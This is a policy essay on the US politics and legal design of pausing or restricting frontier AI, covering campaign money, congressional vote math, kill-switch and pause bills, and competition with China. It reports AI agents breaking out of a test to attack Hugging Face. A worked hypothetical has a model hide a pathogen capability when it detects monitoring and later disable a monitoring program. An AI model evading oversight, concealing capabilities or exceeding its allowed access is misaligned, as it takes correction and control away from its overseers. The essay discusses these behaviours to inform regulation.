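The AI industry's best-known political committee is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed it in the summer of 2025 as part of a $100 million effort against strict AI rules. That figure is the size of the fund, not the amount it spent on the midterms. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that Republicans thanked for helping to defeat Democrats in 2024, and the two share a spokesman.

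Some of the money on the other side came from within the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and is led by former members of Congress from both parties. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on its own advertising in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, but as a charity it can't endorse candidates. Together these two sums are a little over a quarter of Leading the Future's fund. Anthropic's gift helped narrow the gap, but it also gave Massie and other critics a good example of a company paying to elect the people who will regulate it.

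Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which set safety standards for frontier AI in the state. He was running in a crowded Democratic primary for Congress and was far from being the front-runner. Weigel reported that the attack boosted his campaign. Bores said Leading the Future's backers sounded "terrified". The group's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, described him as a tool of the effective altruism movement.

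The attack gave Bores useful publicity, but the race could not show whether voters reward or punish support for AI safety. Leicht wrote in January that Bores would probably lose simply because there were so many candidates, and that the committee could then claim a win. The committee could also benefit without changing many votes. A legislator who sees $100 million ready to be spent against sponsors of AI bills may decide not to sponsor one, and election results would not capture that effect.

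Within days of the attack, the committee's nonprofit arm began running ads calling for national AI standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property. The industry's supporters had evidently noticed that these arguments were popular. If both sides promise to protect children, a candidate can take money from either and still claim to support safeguards, so campaigners need to ask candidates about specific bills.

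Data centers offer better evidence that AI can matter in elections. By Weigel's account, Democrats won wherever they campaigned for limits on AI in November 2025, and several of their candidates demanded that companies pay more for the electricity their data centers use. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that month, so measuring the issue's effect would require comparing these candidates with similar Democrats who didn't mention AI.

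The same caution applies to the 2026 midterms. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". Yet *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) attributes the party's recovery to Trump's erratic leadership and to strong candidates. Mary Peltola, who took the last Senate seat to change hands, campaigned in Alaska on the cost of living. She described villages, all far from any data center, where a household pays $1,500 a month for electricity. Democrats can fairly claim that voters wanted a change of government, but not that they voted for a pause on frontier AI.

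### The votes in January 2027

Democrats will hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). Their Senate caucus will have 56 of 100 members (Altimari and Lesniewski, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, 2026), including two who are not Democrats (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). The table assumes that every member votes.

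| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed if no Democrat defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | At least 258 | 0 |
| End debate on a bill in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 258 | Up to 32 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A bill that Trump is willing to sign needs only four Republican votes in the Senate. Overriding his veto takes 11 of the 44 Republican senators (a quarter) and about 32 of the roughly 177 Republican representatives (nearly a fifth). These Republicans would also have to vote against their own president on an issue he cares about.

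It is optimistic to assume that no Democrat defects. Mesa notes that the party's winners include at least five candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, but also moderates like James Talarico and Roy Cooper, who took Republican Senate seats in Texas and North Carolina, both states Trump had carried. Suppose a tenth of House Democrats, or 26 members, and five senators in the Democratic caucus opposed a pause. The House could still pass it with 232 Democratic votes, but ending debate in the Senate would take nine Republicans instead of four. Overriding a veto would take 58 Republicans in the House and 16 in the Senate.

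Budget bills can avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement, which is how Republican leaders hoped to pass their ban on state AI laws in 2025. But Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A tax on large training runs might qualify, but an order to stop training almost certainly would not.

The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus gives some idea of where Republican votes might come from. Representatives Whitesides and Beyer, both Democrats, and Moran, a Republican, launched it on 19 November. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls it notable that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Including Moran, the caucus has eight Republicans, three of them from Utah. If all eight return in January and vote for a restriction, they will supply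 a quarter of the Republican votes needed in the House to override a veto.

The caucus's members may well not vote together. They include Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act would require audits and reports. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) describes plans to develop proposals, endorse existing bipartisan bills and have developers and experts brief members soon after an incident. The caucus has no power to send a bill to the floor, because committees and party leaders control that. Its briefings could matter more than its endorsements, because after another incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, more legislators would know what had happened and which bill was ready.

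Leicht thought Trump would probably sign a compromise on AI, since vetoing a rare consensus in Congress would hurt Vice President JD Vance's chances of becoming president. That forecast is reasonable for a bill that includes preemption and child safety and has something for every faction, but it gives much less reason to expect him to sign a pause.

### Broad and modest, narrow and strong, or quiet

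Some advocates favor the broadest possible alliance behind a modest demand, such as audits. Such an alliance could get a law passed soon, and success might make its members willing to try for more. The law would also have more legitimacy because people with very different politics had helped write it. But legislators might then consider the problem solved. Leicht warns that safety advocates could support laws that do little and become known for favoring any regulation at all.

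A narrower alliance could ask for what its members think the danger requires, as Sanders and Casar have done. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has joined the calls for a pause, according to Newsweek. Even if a strong demand fails, it shows how serious its backers think the risk is, makes milder bills look moderate, and leaves a drafted bill ready if a disaster suddenly changes opinion. But opponents can use an unpopular demand to discredit everyone who wants limits, and a ban supported only by the left would not have the votes to override a veto.

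Other advocates prefer to work quietly with officials and companies. Persuading one committee chair takes fewer people than persuading a million voters, and officials can discuss secret evidence or admit doubts in private. The industry has shown that this can work. In 2024, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Obernolte said requiring licenses for frontier AI was the wrong path. Lieu, who had earlier been "freaked out" by advanced systems, said he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop.

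By July 2026 Obernolte was sponsoring audits and Lieu was sponsoring a kill switch. AI agents that broke into other companies' systems had probably done more to change the debate than any lobbyist. Incidents like these can also undo the results of quiet persuasion, which favors whoever has the most staff and the best access, usually the companies. If the public later learns that a rule came from a private bargain, that may discredit the rule, as Anthropic found when its draft leaked.

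People who fear catastrophe have good reason to worry about broad alliances. Their allies could use the alliance's money and attention to pursue rules on copyright, electricity prices or companion apps, none of which would stop a dangerous training run. Florida's partnership with the Future of Life Institute is a small example. The problem would become serious in the last week of a negotiation, when party leaders offered to pass the child-safety half of a bill if its supporters dropped the half about frontier AI. Most of the alliance's members would accept, reasonably from their point of view, unless they had agreed beforehand to refuse.

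Supporters of a broad alliance reply that specialists in catastrophic risk don't have the votes to pass anything alone. If they have too little influence to steer a broad alliance, they probably also have too little to win without one. Some advocates add that a pause may suit a broad alliance better than technical rules, because mandatory tests for biological weapons offer nothing to an illustrator or a teacher, while a halt to more capable models gives both time. This is true for people who fear how future models will affect their work, but less true for those who object to a product already on sale.

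Leicht proposes to build frontier safety into issues voters already care about, so that legislators can't easily remove it. A child-safety law, for instance, could require tests for deception and for flattery that encourages dependence, instead of just checking users' ages. Those tests would also help researchers who study whether more capable models deceive their developers. The method works best for testing and disclosure. A limit on training would be hard to hide inside a law about children, and the public would have little reason to accept a limit adopted that way.

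The right allies depend on which restriction an advocate wants. Audits or incident reports could pass with the Democratic majority, four Republican senators and a president who sees some benefit in signing, so a broad alliance or quiet negotiation could be enough. A pause that Trump opposes needs votes from dozens of Republicans, which activists on the left can't deliver. Its advocates should focus mostly on evangelical leaders, Republican parents' groups, right-wing populists and security hawks, even if this makes progressives somewhat less enthusiastic. They should also ask each partner to commit privately to voting against any deal that removes the limits on frontier AI, because a partner who refuses isn't an ally on this issue.

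They may not have long. Leicht expects the best chance to pass a law to come soon after the new Congress meets and to end around late 2027, when presidential candidates will start to gain more from fighting about AI than from settling the matter.

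## Deciding who may stop AI development, and by what rule

A coalition with enough votes to restrict frontier AI still has to decide who can order a stop, on what evidence and for how long. Companies will take a rule more seriously if they can predict when it will apply to them. They are also more likely to accept a decision against them if they know how officials reached it and can challenge it.

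Four proposals from 2026 differ widely on who may stop AI development and by what rule. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new department can regulate it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after a serious incident.

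Amodei's November essay outlines five principles for a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes most of them. The principles would let the government block individual models, although Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets up four layers of oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

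| Choice | Sanders–Casar ban | AI Kill Switch Act | Amodei's principles | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Anyone building superintelligence or advanced AI | Large companies that sell access to costly AI systems | Companies at or near the frontier, including their internal work | The companies that signed |
| Threshold | For the ban: human-level performance across many tasks, or the ability to overpower humanity | $500 million in yearly AI revenue and $100 million in computing power | Capability levels | None; companies join by choice |
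| What triggers a stop | The law itself | A serious incident outside testing | An unacceptable risk, or a much more capable model | The company's own judgment |
| Who decides | Congress, then a new cabinet department | Secretary of Homeland Security | The government; a qualified agency can lengthen the wait | The company and its board |
| Standard of proof | None in the sponsors' summary | None | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | The company's own |
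| Appeal | None in the sponsors' summary | To the Secretary, and to a federal appeals court | A "well-defined administrative process" | Not needed |
| What ends the stop | A working department with rules and model reviews | No provision | The end of a 60- to 90-day wait, or better safety | The company's own judgment |
| Who inspects | The new department | Homeland Security | Agencies or licensed organizations, plus embedded evaluators | Auditors that the companies hire |

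### Companies, models or uses

A law can regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It can also regulate all models above a stated level, or large developers as companies, regardless of what they are building. Rules about uses protect the most familiar victims and have the longest legal history, but they can't stop development, because a model in training has no users yet.

In the proposal that the Carnegie Endowment published in 2025, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies. They wrote that the computing power used in one training run is an increasingly poor guide to danger, because developers also improve models after the main training run and by letting them reason for longer. Much of the risk also depends on a company's conduct, including how it guards its models against theft and what it lets them do internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan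 would choose which companies to regulate by a measure such as total spending on AI research, which would spare universities and most startups.

The Hugging Face intrusion supports their argument, because an inspector who examined only the finished model would have learned nothing about the staff's decision to let OpenAI's test continue. But a small company can build something dangerous, and looking at spending would be a poor way to find it. A law that in practice applies to five companies also gives a hostile government a short list of targets, and those five can complain that Congress singled them out.

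A pause works best when it combines rules for whole companies with rules for specific models or training runs. It makes sense to require a whole company to report, keep its models secure and admit inspectors. An order to stop should name a model or a training run, because an order against the company could also cut off hospitals and banks that use its older, safer products.

### Setting the threshold

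The AI Kill Switch Act sets tests for both the company and the system. The company must both run the system and offer it to others, although PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, describes the covered companies as those that do either. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing. A laboratory that spent $1 billion on training but sold nothing would therefore not be covered.

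Dollar thresholds are easy to check, which helps credibility, but they let developers use more computing as prices fall. If the price of cloud computing halved, a developer could use twice as much before reaching $100 million. To address this, the Act requires the Secretary to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary has to consider the burden on small businesses and the potential of AI to advance cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. Yearly updates would keep the law current, but they would also let one official change which companies it covers without a vote in Congress.

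Capability is closer to what people fear. The Sanders–Casar ban would cover AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". A regulator could argue that the best models of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks, and a company could reply that they still fail at many jobs an ordinary office worker can do. Until someone settles what "matches" means, neither the public nor the companies can know whether the permanent ban applies to products already on sale.

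Supporters of pacing disagree about whether to limit capabilities or inputs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the same group, would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than block capable models until their safety improves. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, agrees that limits on inputs are easy to measure but thinks companies could game them fairly easily, for example by booking an experiment as work for customers.

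In June, Amodei proposed that models above a computing threshold be required to undergo testing, and that the government be able to block a model only because of what the tests found. This combination is sensible because a crude threshold does less harm when crossing it leads to testing instead of an automatic block.

### What triggers a stop

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred, and broader in that many of the listed incidents fall well short of catastrophe. The list includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage, but also interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor,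 and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers should be free to provoke bad behavior in a laboratory without fear of a shutdown order, so the exception is reasonable. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI could argue that the exception covered the whole episode, while the government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the locked environment. The sponsors cited the attack as a reason for their bill, so they should make sure the bill applies to it.

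A law that allows a stop only after an incident is easier to defend politically, because its supporters can cite a real event, but it may act too late. Stopping a model because of a test result prevents harm, but it requires people to accept large losses over something that happened only in a laboratory. It also gives companies a reason not to look hard for danger, so the law has to require testing by someone outside the company.

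IFP, an innovation policy think tank, suggests a trigger aimed at AI that does AI research. Regulators would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and crossing a threshold would bring incentives to shift resources. This "if-then" design may appeal to people who doubt that research will ever be automated to that degree, since they would expect the rule never to take effect.

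Amodei's proposed waiting period would not require a finding of danger. Developers could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei said that Anthropic's own 14-day wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Because the wait is automatic, officials would not have to accuse anyone to impose it, and they would have little chance to play favorites unless they changed its length.

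The wait would have a modest effect. Lifland's group estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the group generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. A law limited to "significantly" better models would probably achieve less, because a company could release ten small upgrades instead of one big one.

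### Who decides, and how much proof they need

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. All of these officials work for the president, which makes a quick decision possible and gives voters someone to blame. But a president could press them to act, or not to act, for political reasons. Sanders and Casar's new department would have the same weakness, even with its board of outside experts, which would only advise it.

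An independent commission with members from both parties would be slower but harder for one person to control. That protection has weakened, though. Members of the Federal Trade Commission have fixed terms by law, but Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025. Company boards, which make the final decision under the Accord, know the most and are the least likely to stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

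Whoever decides also needs a standard of proof, meaning how sure they must be. Most debate is about the burden of proof, meaning whether the government must prove that a model is dangerous or the company must prove that it is safe. An example with invented numbers shows that the standard can matter more. Suppose 5% of new frontier models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of those but also 10% of the safe ones.

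Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 45 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 32% chance of being dangerous. If the government has to prove that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it can't stop a flagged one. Shifting the burden of proof to the company changes nothing if the standard stays the same, because the company can show that its model is probably safe. But if the company has to show at least a 99% chance of safety, a flagged model fails, while a model that passes the test can go ahead because its chance of being safe is 99.4%.

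A strict standard protects the public but also blocks the 95 safe models. Requiring more proof for longer stops is one way to limit that harm. For example, reasonable suspicion could justify a two-week stop, while a stop of several months would require a hearing and a finding that the risk exceeds a published level. Criminal law works somewhat like this, since police need less evidence to arrest someone than prosecutors need to imprison them.

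The AI Kill Switch Act sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's decision, but it requires the response to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which would give a court something to review. Amodei's phrase "unacceptable risk" sets a standard but doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable. Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather have the government make them than companies with a stake in the answer.

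### Appeals and the end of a stop

A company that receives an order under the AI Kill Switch Act has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

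Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense in an emergency, because a model that is copying itself could do damage before the court rules. But the company needs to be able to appeal quickly to someone other than the official who signed the order, and the Act gives the court no deadline. American surveillance law has a better rule. The attorney general can authorize emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent but has to apply to a judge within seven days. If Congress adopted a similar rule for AI, a shutdown order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a week.

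The appeal is also one-sided, because a company can challenge an order but the Act gives nobody else a way to demand a decision if the Secretary ignores a serious incident. People who fear catastrophe have as much reason to distrust the Secretary as the companies do. A right to petition for a stop and receive a written answer within a fixed time would help them, although campaigners and business rivals would certainly file some weak petitions.

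The AI Kill Switch Act also has no clause on how an order ends. Sanders and Casar do set a condition for ending their pause, but it concerns an institution rather than safety, so a department that hurriedly published weak rules would satisfy it. A president who wanted to keep the laboratories closed could also prolong the pause indefinitely by delaying the department's work.

Sanders's data center bill of March has an even less certain end. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until legislation is enacted that protects the public from AI. A minority able to block that legislation could prolong the moratorium. The bill may be designed this way to press the industry to accept a law, but companies and their workers will find it hard to see this as fair.

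The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei proposed as a model in June, shows how a stop can end. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people. It let the plane fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had redesigned the faulty software and the agency had set new training requirements for pilots. AI regulators will often find it harder to identify what has to change, because engineers can locate a fault in flight software but may not know why a model deceived its testers.

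### Inspectors' pay and other safeguards against capture

Under the Accord, companies hire their own auditors. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left room for later legislation. Such legislation could change who hires the auditors. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves verification to the government, through audits, telemetry or on-site inspections. Amodei would accept verification by either public agencies or government-licensed private organizations.

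Public funding is the simplest way to keep inspectors from depending on the companies they inspect. The Great American AI Act, a House package from June, would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year for three years, according to Your AI Reference (2026). That annual amount equals the computing budget at which a single AI system comes under the AI Kill Switch Act, so the center would have to choose carefully what to test. Congress can also cut the money if the industry wins enough support there. Compulsory fees on developers would be steadier, but an agency that depends on them may start to treat the companies as customers.

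Regulators can depend on companies for expertise and standards as well as money. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX's certification on its behalf because they knew the plane best, and congressional investigators later criticized the arrangement. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems. A publicly paid inspector who applies a company's test is only partly independent.

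Banning officials from working for any company they had regulated for two years after they leave could stop them from going easy on a future employer, but it would make recruitment harder. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, about half of what Anthropic has advertised for entry-level jobs, and few people can evaluate a frontier model. A regulator that offered higher salaries, with part withheld until the two years were over, might attract enough of them. Refusing to hire people from the companies would be a mistake, since hardly anyone else has worked with such models.

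Published reasons let outsiders check whether an agency treats similar cases alike, and they help companies learn how to get a model approved. Some reasons can't be public, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone make it. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from disclosure laws but requires the Secretary to report to Congress on each order. A short public statement of the finding and the remedy, with the dangerous details in a secret annex for legislators, would make more of the decision public.

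Giving seats to outside groups can bring in people whom the companies don't pay. Sanders and Casar's advisory board would consist of AI experts, many of whom have probably worked for an AI lab or taken grants from one. Unions, child-safety groups and churches are more independent of the industry, but they have their own aims and may know little about testing models. Even without a vote on each order, it could be useful for them to have the right to see the evidence and publish a dissent.

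Giving small developers lighter duties answers the complaint that regulation protects incumbents. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026), Mingdong He finds that the costs of complying with Europe's data protection law fall as firms get larger. He distinguishes prohibitions from licensing rules, and argues that licensing suits medicines but not frontier AI research. The Sanders–Casar pause would begin as a prohibition and could turn into something like licensing once the department began to review models. A small developer might find that second stage harder, because it would need lawyers as well as a safe model. It is reasonable to exempt small developers from paperwork, but not from an order to stop a dangerous model, because that would defeat the order's purpose.

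Automatic expiry forces legislators to reconsider a rule that has come to serve the industry. For example, the part of the Great American AI Act that overrides state laws would expire after three years. Expiry suits temporary powers and concessions to companies, but if the whole law expires, companies can wait for it to lapse.

Lawsuits are a further protection if all of these fail. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that persuaded a friendly regulator to approve a model would still have to answer to a jury. Liability helps with ordinary accidents but not with a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it.

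### A government that turns the power on its critics

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still don't want the government to be able to stop it. Companies can mislead the public and sell dangerous products, but only the state can imprison people who disobey. As AI becomes part of how people write, search and organize, an official who can switch off a model can also silence its users. The official may never need to use this power, because a company that needs approval for its next model will hesitate to criticize the president, refuse a military contract or let its chatbot give an unflattering answer about the government.

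A pause that exempts military and intelligence work could also leave the state as the only holder of the strongest AI systems. Amodei wrote in June that granting the state too much power "is the road to tyranny", and warned that AI could help someone seize power by getting around democratic oversight. An army of autonomous drones would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. On this view, having several competing companies with powerful AI is safer than having one government control all of it.

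The administration's retaliation against Anthropic, which a federal judge found unlawful, shows that this risk is real. An official with the same motives could do much more damage under the AI Kill Switch Act. The Act's list of incidents includes any case where a system conceals an action from a monitor or pursues an unintended goal. The official could probably find such a case at every large AI company, use it as a pretext against a disfavored one, and ignore it at a friendly one.

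Supporters of a stopping power usually reply that courts can prevent abuse. Anthropic did win before Judge Lin, but appeals under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon in the company's other case. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. A company that wins after six months may already have lost its lead and many of its customers.

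Dividing the authority protects better against abuse. An order could require the agreement of a technical agency and a judge, or of commissioners from both parties, so that no one person could misuse the power alone. Getting everyone's agreement takes longer, though, and each additional person who has to agree is also someone the companies can persuade to refuse. A short emergency order from one official, followed by a decision from several, would limit both problems.

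Narrow grounds for blocking a model make it harder for a government to block one on a pretext. In June Amodei wanted the blocking power to cover only cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up those risks. He also asked for protection against political favoritism. His November version is broader. The tests would also look for "other key national security risks", and the government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The June wording would be safer, because the Pentagon has already invoked national security against his own company.

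The best reply is that officials can already stop models without a new law. The administration has used export controls to keep Anthropic's best models off the market. Leicht expects that if no workable design is ready when politicians become alarmed about AI's speed, they will "just shut down a lab or two". A statute with defined triggers and a quick appeal could therefore leave officials with less discretion than they have now, but only if it were the sole legal way to stop a model on safety grounds. Otherwise officials could still use export controls whenever the statute was inconvenient.

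### Letting citizens decide what risk is acceptable

Whether to accept a 1% chance of disaster in return for better medicines is a value judgment that no test can settle. Engineers can estimate the chance, but they have no special right to decide for everyone else whether to accept it. A citizens' assembly is one way to decide. Organizers select people by lottery so that they resemble the population, pay them to attend, let them question experts with different views, and ask them for recommendations.

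Ireland has the best-known record with citizens' assemblies. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens recommended a liberal abortion law, and 66% of voters chose in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban. Politicians had avoided both subjects for years until the assemblies gave them a reason to act. Opponents of each change also had a fair chance to defeat it in the referendum.

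Elsewhere, governments have often made little use of the work of citizens' assemblies. In 2004 an assembly of 160 people in British Columbia proposed a new voting system. It won almost 58% in a referendum the next year, but the government had required 60%. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected three of them immediately and weakened others. The members graded the government's response 3.3 out of 10. Belgium held a panel of 60 citizens on AI in early 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act.

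An assembly would be much too slow to rule on a dangerous model, since the French convention took about nine months. But it could decide in advance how much risk should justify a stop, what evidence should end one, and whether military projects should get an exemption. Congress would have to promise a vote on the results, because companies have no reason to prepare for recommendations that legislators can ignore. People would also fight over who gets to speak to the assembly, because experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe and whoever chooses the witnesses could influence the outcome.

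Such an assembly could add legitimacy that the companies and an administration cannot, especially among people who trust neither party on AI. It would do little for credibility, which depends on inspectors and penalties.

### One dangerous test result under two proposals

Suppose a company with $3 billion in yearly AI revenue finishes training a model using $400 million of computing power. On day 10, an outside tester finds that the unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that it hides this ability when it detects monitoring. The dates below are invented, except for the deadlines in the bill and the length of Amodei's wait.

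Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the discovery has no legal effect. The Act lists concealing a capability as an incident, but this happened in a structured test, so the company doesn't have to report it and the Secretary can't order a stop. The company starts using the model internally, and on day 30 the model disables a monitoring program on the company's network. That counts as an incident, so the company has until day 45 to report it.

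The Secretary orders a shutdown on day 47. The company must preserve the model's parameters and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The government then checks that it has. The company might argue that the law doesn't apply to a model it has never offered to anyone, since the definition covers only companies that make "such technology" available to others. It has until day 49 to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary may or may not respond by day 54. The company has until day 107 to go to court.

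On day 80 the company repairs the model, but nobody has a duty to examine the repair. The Secretary could lift the order the next day or leave it in place for years. An appeal may not help, because the order was justified on day 47, and that is what a court would normally review.

Amodei's principles would allow the government to act on the test result. The tester informs the agency on day 10, the company gets five days to respond, and the agency blocks release and internal use on day 15. The model is therefore not on the company's network on day 30 and can't disable the monitor. The company retrains it by day 50 while embedded evaluators watch. Testers then use new tests, since the model may have learned to pass the old ones, and the agency lifts the block on day 70.

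The model still can't help build its successor until the waiting period ends. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait starts when training ends and allows safety and security work in the meantime. If the legal wait also ran from the end of the original training, a 60-day wait would end before the agency lifted its block, and a 90-day wait would add only 20 days. If the wait restarted after retraining, it would end between day 110 and day 140. A bill would need to specify the starting date. Otherwise, every company that had to retrain a model would claim the earlier date.

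## Answering the objection that China would not pause

Congress can halt a training run in California but not one in Beijing. Many opponents of a pause conclude that an American law would slow the country that worries about catastrophic risk while leaving its main rival free to continue.

### The objection and the people who make it

If the United States stopped all frontier training for two years, Chinese developers, who are some months behind, would probably catch up in the first year and then move ahead. The danger would remain, because an AI system can escape its developers or help a terrorist make a pathogen as easily from a Chinese data center as from an American one. Americans would have weaker models to defend themselves with and would know less about what was coming. Once voters noticed that they had given up growth and security without becoming safer, they would end the pause, and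 they might ignore the next warning.

Adam Thierer, who had opposed licensing in 2023, objected to the employees' letter of July 2026 on the grounds that a global pacing body would not constrain China and would leave America more vulnerable, according to The AI Daily Brief. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves.

Republican leaders made a similar argument in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. David Sacks had already reached the same conclusion from Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model released in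 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet".

The objection is much weaker against rules milder than a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a company might spend $25 million a year on the kind of safety testing that nonprofits now do, while training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion or more. Testing would add about a thousandth to that cost, although people at the laboratories said that staff and added complexity would be the larger burden. A country can't lose the race over burdens like these the way it could by stopping for two years.

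### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates put the US lead over China at some number of months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind. At the end of October, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimated that the US led by a few months in research but by several years in computing power, with about nine times as much as China. In December Lifland wrote that the lead was far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks alignment requires.

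Kimi K3 shows why the American lead is hard to measure. It outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, at roughly 40% lower cost. But Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos, which it had disclosed three months earlier. Comparing products on sale therefore understates the American lead when American companies hold back their strongest systems. It could also overstate the lead if China's government trains its most dangerous models in secret, a possibility Amodei raised in July.

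A pause of more than a few months could therefore use up the whole American lead, so the objection is strong against a long pause by the United States alone. It is weaker as an argument that such a pause would not reduce the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and if American companies are the first to reach each dangerous level of capability, stopping them delays that level until China reaches it.

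### A short pause that spends part of the lead

One answer is that the United States could use its lead to pause even if China carried on. If it is six months ahead, it can stop for three months and still be three months ahead. It could also slow down instead of stopping. At three-quarters speed it would lose a quarter of a month every month, so a six-month lead would last two years. The total delay would still be only six months, but spreading it over two years may make the time more useful to safety researchers.

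Six months may not be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but the lead doesn't allow that much time. Lifland expects the work to take many years, and criticizes Amodei for writing as if a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. A short American pause is therefore best suited to tasks that take weeks or months, such as securing a model against theft or installing monitoring after an incident.

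Parrack is more optimistic because he would cap the computing power that laboratories spend on research while letting them deploy AI as usual. A country with nine times its rival's computing power can run many more AI systems at once, even if the rival's models are equally good, so it could lose its research lead and still keep most of its economic and military advantage. This argument holds as long as quantity can make up for quality, but it would fail if China reached rapid recursive self-improvement first despite having less computing power. The nine-to-one advantage is also divided among several competing American companies.

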